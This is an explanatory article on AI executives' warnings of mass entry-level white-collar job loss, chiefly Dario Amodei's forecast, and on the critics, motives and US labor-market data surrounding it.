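# AI company leaders' warnings of mass white-collar job loss and its social consequences

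## What Amodei predicted and why he fears for society

Since 2025, several leaders of AI companies have warned that the technology they sell could put large numbers of office workers out of a job. The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and formerly vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 28 May 2025, *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the American news site Axios, published an interview with him. It opened with his forecast, still debated, that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20%.

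### The forecast and its wording

Entry-level white-collar jobs are first jobs in office professions such as law, finance, consulting and software. Examples include junior paralegals who review documents and new programmers who fix minor bugs. The forecast included no official definition of the phrase and no count of the jobs it covers, so nobody can say exactly how many jobs "half" would be. Displacement means that people lose work because AI does it instead. Layoffs are the visible form, but a firm that never fills a vacant post also displaces someone, who may never know it. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. It excludes people who stop looking, so it could understate the damage if many graduates gave up.

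The US unemployment rate was a little above 4% when the interview appeared. It had peaked at 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and at nearly 15% in April 2020, during the pandemic. The low end of Amodei's range would match a very bad recession, and the US has not seen unemployment as high as the top end since the 1930s.

The column paraphrases Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, without quoting him directly on any of those figures. The closest quotation comes from his sketch of a future with a cure for cancer, annual growth of 10% and no budget deficit, in which "20% of people don't have jobs". Taken literally, that 20% isn't an unemployment rate, since people without jobs include children and pensioners. He also predicted that companies would move from AI that helps workers to AI that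 does the work itself in "as little as a couple of years or less".

The Axios reporters themselves chose the word "bloodbath" and supplied the estimate that tens of millions of jobs could disappear in a very short time. They attributed to "Amodei and others" a sequence in which employers stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, then swap the remaining staff for AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. They listed recent cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike as early signs, but they quoted only CrowdStrike citing AI as a reason.

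Amodei put the forecast in writing himself in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI (Amodei, 2026). He cautioned at the outset that he meant to convey neither certainty nor "even likelihood". Further on, he recalled predicting that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, even as it sped up growth and science. The essay therefore confirms that the share of jobs and the timeframe are his, but its wording differs from the Axios report. Axios used "wipe out", while he wrote "displace" in one passage and "disrupted" in another, and a disrupted job may survive in a changed form. He also left out the unemployment figure, and he corrected readers who thought he had said AI was already displacing workers, agreeing that it probably was not.

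Axios reported that others in the industry said similar things in the same months. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that his company and its rivals would probably have an AI that year that could do a mid-level engineer's coding, and that this would eventually reduce the need for people to do it. Aneesh Raman, chief economic opportunity officer at LinkedIn, wrote in the New York Times that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder". Other leading AI executives privately told the Axios reporters that they had the same fear. Unlike the others, Amodei attached numbers and a date to his prediction, and then tried to explain the mechanism.

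### Why he expects this time to be different

Amodei accepts the obvious objection to such forecasts, that machines have been taking over work for 250 years and people have kept finding more of it. There was never a fixed quantity of work to share out, or "lump of labor". He uses farming as the example. At first, better plows made farmers more productive at parts of the job, and their wages rose. Then threshing machines and seed drills took over some parts entirely. Farmers did a shrinking share of the work, but each hour yielded more, so their wages and perhaps even their numbers kept rising. Finally, combine harvesters and tractors did almost everything, farm employment collapsed, and people moved into factories and later into offices. Some 90% of Americans once lived on farms, and the figure is now in the low single digits.

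The middle stage is an instance of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use raises total demand for it. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. The same can happen to human work. If machines take over a share *s* of a job, a worker who spends all her time on the rest can produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as before, which is ten times as much at 90% automation and a hundred times as much at 99%. Employment in the occupation does not fall as long as customers want that much more of the product.

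This can fail if customers don't want ten times as many contracts or audits, or if *s* reaches 1, leaving the worker no remaining tasks to specialize in. In the past, the second case ended well because displaced farmers could move into other work. Much of Amodei's argument is about why office workers might not be able to.

Amodei starts with the speed of AI progress. In about two years, he writes, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. Because people retrain slowly and labor markets take time to adjust, he argues that this speed makes the transition unusually painful, though it does not by itself stop employment from recovering afterwards.

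The breadth of the technology matters more for any lasting loss. Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law requires similar general abilities, though the specific knowledge differs. If a machine disrupted only one of these fields, a junior analyst could move to another, and a student could change majors. If AI disrupts all three at once, along with many similar occupations, they lose those options. New occupations may not help either. Farmers could take up factory work because the machines that replaced them on the land could not also run the factory. An AI that matches people's general mental abilities would also be good at whatever new jobs its arrival creates. Amodei calls such a technology a "general labor substitute", meaning that it can replace people across most kinds of work at once, including the jobs they would otherwise move into.

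The strength of this argument depends on how capable the AI is. By "powerful AI" Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and to run as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. The comparison with tractors looks weak for such a system, but the old pattern could return if AI falls short of that standard and has persistent blind spots.

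Amodei therefore addresses the tasks that AI still does badly. Jobs have usually survived automation because machines left some tasks to people, such as loading the raw material. He argues that AI companies deliberately look for such gaps by measuring each new model's weaknesses, then collect examples of the tasks it fails at and train the next model on them. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people took this for an inherent limit, but developers fixed it. He says that developers fix nearly every such weakness, often within months. In the arithmetic above, *s* keeps rising toward 1 while the worker is still learning to specialize in the remaining tasks. However, a wrongly drawn hand is easy to notice and to correct through training, while the need for someone to take responsibility for a decision, or a client's wish to deal with a person, may not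 reflect a gap in ability at all.

His remaining reason is that AI has been advancing from the bottom of the range of human ability upward. In programming, he says, Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong. People who lose out because they have the wrong skill can learn another, but that won't help those whose general level of ability AI has surpassed, and he fears that they could form an unemployed or very low-paid "underclass". He notes a milder precedent in computers and the internet, which some economists believe favored skilled workers and increased wage inequality.

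This claim is bolder than the original forecast, and it concerns different people. New law graduates lack experience, not talent. If AI replaces them because their tasks are routine, some could still rise by another route, whereas the underclass argument applies to people who would struggle on any route. Both claims would apply to the graduates only if AI keeps improving quickly enough to surpass their abilities as well as perform their first-year duties.

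Amodei concedes that many firms will adopt AI slowly, and that in some places it will take years. His forecast therefore stops at half of entry-level jobs and allows up to five years, even though he expects AI to be capable of most or all jobs much sooner. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, reads him as expecting this within two years. In Amodei's view, slow adoption only delays the job losses, since startups built around AI can help old firms adopt it or take their customers. He also responds to the suggestion that people could move into physical work. Machines already do much of that work, and he expects powerful AI to speed up the design of robots and then to control them.

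### From lost jobs to weaker democracy

Amodei's deeper worry is political. He told Axios that a large part of the population might no longer be able to contribute much to the economy. Democracy's balance of power, he said, rests on the average person having "leverage through creating economic value", and without that leverage "Inequality becomes scary". *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Lockwood's reading notes on Amodei's essay, excerpts a later and starker version of the argument, in which democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and without that need "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working".

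Workers have leverage because they can strike, leave for a rival, or stop paying the income taxes that fund the state. A government or an employer that needs them therefore has a reason to bargain even without goodwill. If AI does the work instead, that reason disappears, regardless of what the constitution says.

Wealth concentrates at the same time, because income that used to go to wages goes to whoever owns the AI. In the passages Lockwood quotes, Amodei imagines revenues of about $3 trillion a year, valuations near $30 trillion and personal fortunes "well into the trillions". He also thinks money and government are already linked. Data centers account for a substantial part of US growth, which ties technology companies' financial interests to the administration's political interests, and he sees the companies' reluctance to criticize the administration as a symptom. This second route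 to a weaker democracy requires only very large fortunes and a government that depends on the firms behind them, so it could occur without mass unemployment.

The best support for Amodei's claim that citizens' loss of economic leverage would weaken democracy is his argument about soldiers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that an automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained human beings would be more likely to refuse. Both arguments rest on the idea that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, which has limited what they could do. If AI removes that need from both the economy and the army, citizens keep their votes but lose most of the power to make rulers respect them.

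The Economic Policy Institute, a labor-oriented think tank in Washington, gives a different account of where workers' leverage comes from. It argues that American workers lost much of their leverage after 1979 because of political choices, such as failing to protect the right to organize and leaving the minimum wage unchanged for long periods. It does not blame technological progress, without which it says the typical worker's pay would have grown even less. If political choices reduced workers' leverage, different choices could presumably restore it, and a further loss from AI is not inevitable. But the institute is explaining decades in which employers still needed workers. It also lists long periods of very low unemployment among the sources of bargaining power, and unemployment of 10–20% would have the opposite effect. Its account therefore weakens the idea that technology alone determines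 workers' leverage, but it mostly does not answer Amodei's worry about a truly general substitute for workers.

A simpler objection is that votes do not depend on work. Politicians court retired people, who produce little for the market, because they turn out to vote. Amodei himself seems to count on the power of voters. Kahn reports that he told the world's billionaires that if they did not support a well-designed tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". A public that can impose such a tax still has power. For this to be consistent with his fear that the public could lose its power, voters must be able to secure a share of the gains while most people still have jobs, but find it harder once wealth and force no longer depend on them. That position is coherent and would explain his urgency, but it is a conjecture, because no modern democracy has ever had an economy that could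 do without most of its people.

City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* challenges the last link, the underclass, from another direction. It argues that a welfare state funded by AI and designed for a world without work could itself create the class of idle dependents it was meant to rescue, because cash transfers generally reduce employment. On this view, a hasty response to AI is more dangerous than the technology itself.

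### How his position moved

Amodei appeared to soften his warnings in May 2026. On 5 May, on stage with JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York, he cited the Jevons paradox. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, everyone does the other 10%, which expands to fill the working day and makes people about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, read this as a change of narrative and suggested that either Amodei had revised his view on new evidence or the talk of a bloodbath had become politically damaging for his company.

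Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* argues that AI can improve the work left to people. A lawyer relieved of document review can give more care to strategy, and a better and cheaper service may attract clients who used to go without. But document review is the junior lawyer's job. Lichtenberg argues that partners keep the valuable tenth of the work, so first-year associates' jobs can disappear even as total demand for legal work grows.

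It was also less of a reversal than it looked, because the emphasis, and perhaps the audience, had changed more than the argument. Amodei had used the same example, with the same 90%, in the January essay to describe how things normally go, before explaining why he would bet against it. In May he immediately qualified it, saying that AI was moving faster than all earlier technologies and that a system under such strain might see "this big disruption".

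A month later, Amodei's June essay returned to the risk of lasting job loss, which he called undesirable and dangerous. He wrote that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom", having been accused of hype for a year. But he saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause such job loss despite everyone's efforts, and said this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In a footnote addressing the May argument, he wrote that the pace of AI may overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage, the principle that people can still earn a living at whatever they are relatively least bad at, even if a machine does everything better. This goes a little further than his January statement that speed alone would only make the transition harder.

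Anthropic hedged more than Amodei did. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework the company released with the essay, sets out what the US government should do at about 5% unemployment, at 10%, and at an unprecedented level, rather than relying on a single forecast, on the grounds that nobody can confidently predict how fast the effects will come. The lowest of these levels is barely above the rate at the time of the Axios interview. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact on the US labor market so far. Amodei had conceded nearly the same thing in January, and his forecast was about what would come next, though the headline presents McCrory's statement as a refutation.

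The warning was still circulating in late 2026, in looser terms. On 25 November, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, attributed to Amodei the view that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level white-collar workers in the next five years. A forecast of "growing numbers" is much harder to get wrong than one of "half". Five years from the first interview would end in May 2030, but five years from the November article would end in late 2031. A forecast whose deadline restarts each time someone repeats it can never be proved wrong, though the article may only restate his older remarks, in which case Amodei has not changed his forecast.

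Most recently, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), a brief item dated 7 December, reports him saying that the risk to jobs may limit how fast the United States deploys AI, and that he opposes a pause by the American industry alone. In May 2025 he had told Axios that nobody could stop the train and that the only option was to steer it. He now seems to accept that fear of unemployment might slow deployment.

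## Critics who call the warnings wrong or self-serving

Critics of Amodei's forecast object that the jobs will not disappear and that he gains by saying they will, and they often make both objections together. Evidence for one does little to support the other, because a forecast that benefits the forecaster is sometimes right, and people often make wrong forecasts with nothing to gain.

### The case that the forecast is wrong

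The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objected within days. In the Wall Street Journal article *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs*, its president, Robert Atkinson (2025), recalled a warning from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that new technologies put 47% of US employment at risk. People have met such disruptions before, Atkinson wrote, and "we adapted to meet them". Tens of thousands of men and boys once set up pins in bowling alleys, and automatic controls later replaced elevator operators. According to ITIF, he thinks it would be good if the country automated half its jobs over the next decade or so. The investor Mark Cuban made a similar point on Bluesky, recalling that America once had more than two million secretaries and predicting that new companies would raise total employment.

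The 47% figure is weaker evidence against Amodei than it looks. Frey and Osborne estimated which occupations machines could technically take over, not how many jobs would go or by when. They also wrote long before today's language models, and Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, note a renewed concern that such forecasts understated the range of occupations exposed.

The economic reasoning behind Atkinson's optimism is stronger. Suppose AI lets each worker in an occupation produce *k* times as much, and competition cuts the price to 1/*k* of what it was. The increase in purchases then depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% cut in price. If *ε* is constant, employment changes by a factor of *k^(ε − 1)*. When workers become ten times as productive, employment doubles if *ε* is 1.3 and halves if *ε* is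 0.7. The Jevons paradox therefore protects jobs in an occupation only where *ε* is at least 1.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in effect assumes that demand for software is highly elastic. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument that pessimists treat demand for code as fixed at a billion lines a day, when "We need a trillion lines of code written". Huang also distinguishes a job's task from its purpose. In his view, a software engineer's task is coding, which AI can do, while the purpose is to solve problems and notice new needs.

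Total employment doesn't have to fall when an occupation shrinks. Customers who spend less on contracts can spend the savings on something else, which somebody has to supply. New technologies also create new tasks. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, points out that US civilian employment has grown by 145% since 1962, though a larger population and more women in paid work account for much of that. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, supports Solomon with a 2018 study by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which she describes as finding that demand from higher productivity typically offsets displacement. Her description overstates the study, which argued that automation can reduce total demand for labor and that the outcome depends heavily on whether new tasks for people appear.

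Amodei agrees that most of this was true in the past, but he expects AI to do the new tasks too, and to arrive too fast for workers to adjust as they did before.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputes how quickly AI will displace workers. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls the idea that AI will erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He says that new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains, and that today's AI is "still not very good at reasoning". AI models have advanced quickly since he said this in May, so the remark about reasoning is now the weakest part of his case. His point about the 15-year delay is harder to dismiss, because firms can be slow to reorganize around a tool that already works.

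Amodei had addressed both points in July 2025 on the *Big Technology* podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). He said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until developers overcame it with reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. On timing, he argued that exponential growth misleads people. Something that doubles every six months is only a sixteenth of the way to its goal two years before it gets there. He also conceded a 20–25% chance that models would stop improving within two years, in which case his warnings would seem "totally silly". However, a forecaster could use the doubling argument to explain away the absence of visible job losses for a long time.

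### Whether the numbers fit together

Atkinson also disputed the size of the threat. He calculated that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal only about six weeks of normal labor-market churn, the constant flow of people out of old jobs and into new ones (ITIF, 2025).

Comparing the loss of seven million jobs with normal turnover makes it sound milder than it would be. About five million Americans leave a job in a typical month through resignation, layoff or retirement, or some seven million every six weeks. But in normal times most of them soon start another, because the old jobs still exist or new ones open. If seven million jobs vanished and nothing replaced them, the unemployment rate in a labor force of roughly 170 million would rise by about four percentage points to around 8%, which would mean a serious recession.

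If Atkinson's count is about right, however, losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as Amodei forecasts, would not by itself produce even 10% unemployment. Reaching 20% would take around 27 million lost jobs, most of them outside entry-level white-collar work. Amodei's job-loss and unemployment forecasts are consistent only if experienced staff also lose their jobs, or if unemployed graduates and shrinking firms reduce their spending so much that other businesses cut jobs too.

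Another objection is that the scenario Amodei described to Axios sounds contradictory. In it, the economy grows at 10% a year while 20% of people have no jobs, a level of unemployment last seen in the Depression. Growth and employment normally rise together, a pattern economists call Okun's law, and people without wages have less to spend.

Rapid economic growth and high unemployment do not contradict each other. Output equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. If unemployment rose from 4% to 20% over five years in a labor force of constant size, employment would fall by about a sixth, or 3.6% a year. For the economy to still grow at 10% a year, output per worker would have to rise by about 14% a year and nearly double in five years. US productivity growth has usually been around 2% a year. An increase to 14% would be extraordinary, but a technology that does the work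 of the people it displaces could in principle achieve it. Okun's law, which links faster growth to falling unemployment, describes economies in which producing more required hiring. Demand need not collapse either, because the income would still go to someone. The owners of AI could spend it or invest it in data centers, or the government could tax it and pass it on.

Lasting unemployment is harder to explain. In an economy growing that fast, someone would presumably want to hire idle people at some wage. In the long run, low pay is a more plausible result than joblessness, unless wages fall below what people will accept or the law allows. The scenario is easiest to believe if it covers only a few years of severe disruption during the transition.

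### Altman's change of mind

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has conceded more to the critics than Amodei has, and he was never as gloomy. In a September 2024 essay he wrote that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. In June 2025 he said on his brother Jack's podcast that "A lot of jobs will go away", but added that people had always been good at finding new things to do and that he did not believe they would ever run out.

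Altman went further at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference on 26 May 2026. *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". He no longer expected the kind of jobs apocalypse that other companies in the field talk about.

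Altman offered no employment figures. His main evidence was a personal experiment in which he let AI answer his email and Slack messages, disliked the result, and went back to answering some of them himself. He concluded that people care about dealing with people. That preference may well protect jobs built on relationships, but it is less relevant to a junior analyst whose spreadsheets no client ever sees. A chief executive's correspondence is also unusually personal for office work. Altman still said of the risk that "it still may" materialize. He withdrew his expectation about how soon entry-level losses would come, but he had believed all along that there would be new work.

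### What Amodei might gain from the warning

The simplest accusation is that the warning is advertising. LeCun told Axios that AI chief executives have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", and that people should ask economists about jobs instead. The charge has some force against Anthropic, whose customers are mainly businesses. Amodei said on the podcast that most of its sales came through the interface that lets other companies build Claude into their software. A finance director may hear a warning that AI can replace a junior employee as an offer to cut costs. Amodei gave Axios his warning after a day on stage promoting Claude's abilities.

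Amodei raised this objection himself in that interview, saying that critics who say "You're just hyping it up" should ask themselves "what if they're right?" His point is that preparing may be worthwhile if the warning has even a modest chance of being correct, though this is not evidence that the forecast is true. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Amodei's word. Tawil argues that the case for acting now does not depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them or create new ones.

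Investors are another possible audience. A company whose software can replace office workers competes for the money employers spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. Belief in mass displacement could therefore justify a much higher valuation. "It's part fundraising", the podcast host Steve Dowling says of executives' talk in Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026). In November 2026, Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in an interview released days before the company's share offering that nearly all humans would become "permanently unemployable". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become "Permanently Unemployable" After Its IPO*, replied that employees like Lin hold equity and profit when investors believe the technology is powerful. But Lin was speaking for himself, and his forecast was far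 more extreme than Amodei's.

The third alleged gain is regulation that burdens rivals. Testing and reporting rules often cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so an established company may welcome rules that a startup cannot afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that harmed startups. His complaint was about AI regulation, although people sometimes cite it as a reply to the jobs forecast. When he repeated it in August 2026, he was again arguing about regulation, and also about who should control access to powerful AI (Fortune, 2026).

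Huang did connect jobs with control of the industry. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says* (Nolan, 2025) reports his answer when he was asked in Paris in June 2025 about the forecast. Huang said Amodei expects AI to put everyone out of work and treats that as a reason why Anthropic "should be the only company building it". He separately argued that companies hire more people when they become more productive.

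Amodei called the claim about control "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" when the podcast's host put it to him that July. He said he had never suggested that only Anthropic should build AI. He said the company publishes its safety research and its rules for testing more powerful models so that competitors can copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". This is a fair answer to the accusation that he wants a monopoly, since he does not appear to have stated the position Huang attributed to him. It does not settle whether rules that Anthropic supports would burden smaller firms more, and it has no bearing on whether the jobs will disappear.

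Amodei's proposed remedy for job losses fits poorly with the theory of regulatory capture. He suggested to Axios a "token tax", under which the government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue that AI companies earn when people use their models and redistribute it. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest", he said. The leading firms would pay the most, because the tax would be proportional to sales. Anthropic would have owed about $135 million a year on the roughly $4.5 billion in yearly revenue that he mentioned in July 2025. The proposal is still only weak evidence of his sincerity, because suggesting a tax costs nothing until a legislature passes it, rivals would pay it too, and a company might think 3% a low price for public tolerance.

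### Why he keeps building it

Some critics' objections do not depend on Amodei lying. Romero (2025), in *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh for the People Selling the Predictions*, takes the warning at face value and replies, "Then stop." He argues that people who believe their product will do such damage have a duty to "avoid or at least compensate for" it, and that telling the victims in advance is little comfort.

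Amodei acknowledged the contradiction to Axios, but said workers would be "already a little bit better off" if the warning got through to them. On the podcast he argued more fully that if one company slowed down, its competitors and America's geopolitical adversaries would carry on, and that delay would also harm people. His father died of an illness, and within three or four years its cure rate had risen from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei hopes AI will bring such advances sooner.

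The first of these reasons shows at most that stopping alone would achieve little. It doesn't justify opposing a collective limit, and a company that keeps going can still choose which products to build and how to sell them. Amodei said he would call for a slowdown if models became much more powerful while the methods for controlling them stayed the same, but he did not say the same about rising unemployment. He has a better answer to the demand for compensation. Besides the tax, he wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic intended to put substantial money behind its policy proposals, including one on job displacement. Whether that amounts to compensation depends on how much of the money reaches people who lose their work.

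### What the motive can prove

Many AI leaders have softened their warnings. Griffiths (2026), in *AI leaders are shifting how they talk about AI's job impact*, a Business Insider article of 13 June, observed that the change came as OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking steps toward public offerings. If alarm raises money, their leaders should have become more alarming at that point. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had said in February that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. He later explained that he had meant tasks such as sending an email, and that the jobs themselves might survive.

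Reassurance can also be good for business. A company about to sell shares wants investors to expect huge revenues, but it wants to avoid hostile voters and new restrictions. In PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*, MIT economist David Autor offered two explanations for the executives' change of tone. They may have noticed that the labor market was not imploding as fast as they had expected, or realized that it was "simply bad business" to say their product would destroy the economy. Personal attacks on AI leaders gave them another reason for caution. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, reported in April that Chris Lehane of OpenAI was asking the industry to tone down its language amid the attacks.

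The theory that executives soften their warnings before selling shares fits Altman's statements fairly well. Reuters had reported only the week before his Sydney remarks that OpenAI was about to file confidentially for an offering. The theory fits Amodei's statements badly. He issued his starkest forecast about a year and a half before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. He sounded more hopeful in May 2026, but only until 10 June, after Anthropic had confirmed that it was preparing to go public, and he was still warning about jobs after the offering. Explaining each of these turns by a different audience would make the theory impossible to test, because both alarm and calm before an offering would count as evidence that he was courting investors.

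Motive affects how much a statement is worth as evidence. Amodei's warning supports the forecast only to the extent that he would be more likely to issue it if it were true than if it were false. If he would say the same thing either way, because it sells Claude, then his saying it should make the forecast seem neither more nor less likely. A listener who discounts him completely would still have the employment figures and the capabilities of AI to judge the forecast by.

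People who dismiss the warnings can also have a financial interest in doing so, and their claims deserve the same discount. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers and benefits when more companies build AI. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to the models he criticizes. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, rejects "the doom and gloom" about jobs, and Axios notes that he has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. LeCun advises people to ask economists, most of whom have a smaller financial stake in the answer. The columnist Ezra Klein found them quite skeptical that mass joblessness is coming, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026). Their skepticism deserves more weight than Huang's, but much of it is based on how earlier technologies affected work, and Amodei's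 central claim is that AI will affect it differently.

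## Whether the jobs are disappearing

Amodei's forecast can be tested against employment figures without judging anyone's motives. The figures can show how large the job losses would have to be and whether losses on a similar scale have begun.

### What the forecast requires

In November 2026, the US labor force was 170.5 million people, of whom 6.9 million, or 4.0%, were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026). About 10 million more people would have to be out of work for the rate to reach 10%, and about 27 million more for it to reach 20%. If all of them came from entry-level white-collar jobs, half of those jobs vanished, and nobody who lost one found other work, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs before the losses for unemployment to reach 10%, and about 54 million for it to reach 20%.

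There is no official count of entry-level white-collar workers, but age gives a rough substitute. Figures for 2025 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that about 30 million people aged 20 to 34 worked in management, professional, sales and office occupations. That count is too broad because it includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, and many 34-year-olds are no longer beginners. A narrower count includes only business and finance, computing and law, which are close to the fields Amodei names. It comes to about 5.7 million people of the same ages in 2024, based on the bureau's *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*.

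Losing half of the narrow group's jobs would raise unemployment to a little under 6%, and losing half of the generous group's would raise it to almost 13%. The lower end of Amodei's range is therefore possible on a broad reading of "entry-level white-collar", but the upper end is impossible on any reading. Fifty-four million is more than half of the roughly 102 million Americans of all ages in those broad occupations. As with Atkinson's smaller count, the remaining job losses would have to come from experienced staff or a deep recession.

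Amodei's window of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so it began only about half a year ago. For the unemployment rate to reach 10% by the end of that window, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 240,000 every month from now on, or by about 650,000 a month to reach 20%.

### The labor market so far

Unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, and from 2.9% to 2.4% among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree. If AI were already putting large numbers of established office workers out of work, the graduate rate should be rising.

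The rest of the November report was weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and the bureau lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reported that economists found the report confusing and hard to reconcile with other indicators. Finance, one of Amodei's examples, has lost 129,000 jobs since a peak in May 2025, the month of his interview. The timing is striking but is not evidence of the cause. Employment in professional and business services barely changed in November.

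A national rate could hide trouble in particular occupations. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic looked for it in *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026). They started from a government database of the tasks that make up about 800 occupations. They counted a task as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and people were using Claude for it at work often enough. They gave full weight to uses that were fully automated and half weight to those in which Claude only assisted. Each occupation's score was the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. Computer programmers scored 75%, and 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero.

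Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment in the group that scored zero. They used the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official rate. The gap between the groups had hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the small change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so they would have noticed if unemployment among exposed workers had doubled from 3% to 6%. They could not have attributed a rise to AI if it hit both groups equally, which might happen if displaced office workers spent less in restaurants and cooks lost their jobs too.

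McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data in July 2026 and again found no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory expected AI to cause no noticeable rise in unemployment over the following year. McCrory attributes this to AI's abilities remaining uneven. No occupation in the government's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and people who know their field get better results from it and recover more often when it makes a mistake.

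Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of McCrory's essay, adds that layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and that labor productivity grew by 2.0% a year from early 2022 to early 2026, up from 1.6% before the pandemic. Amodei's scenario would need about 14%. But McCrory's expectation runs only to mid-2027, nearly three years before Amodei's window closes, so both men could be right.

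### Fewer first jobs for the young

The evidence looks different for people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The three Stanford economists followed a fixed set of those firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, here an estimate of how much of an occupation's work language models could do.

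Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had about 110 young workers at the end for every 100 at the start, instead of 89. The much-quoted 19% is the size of that shortfall, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Employment in the whole age group fell by only about 2%, and older workers showed no comparable gap.

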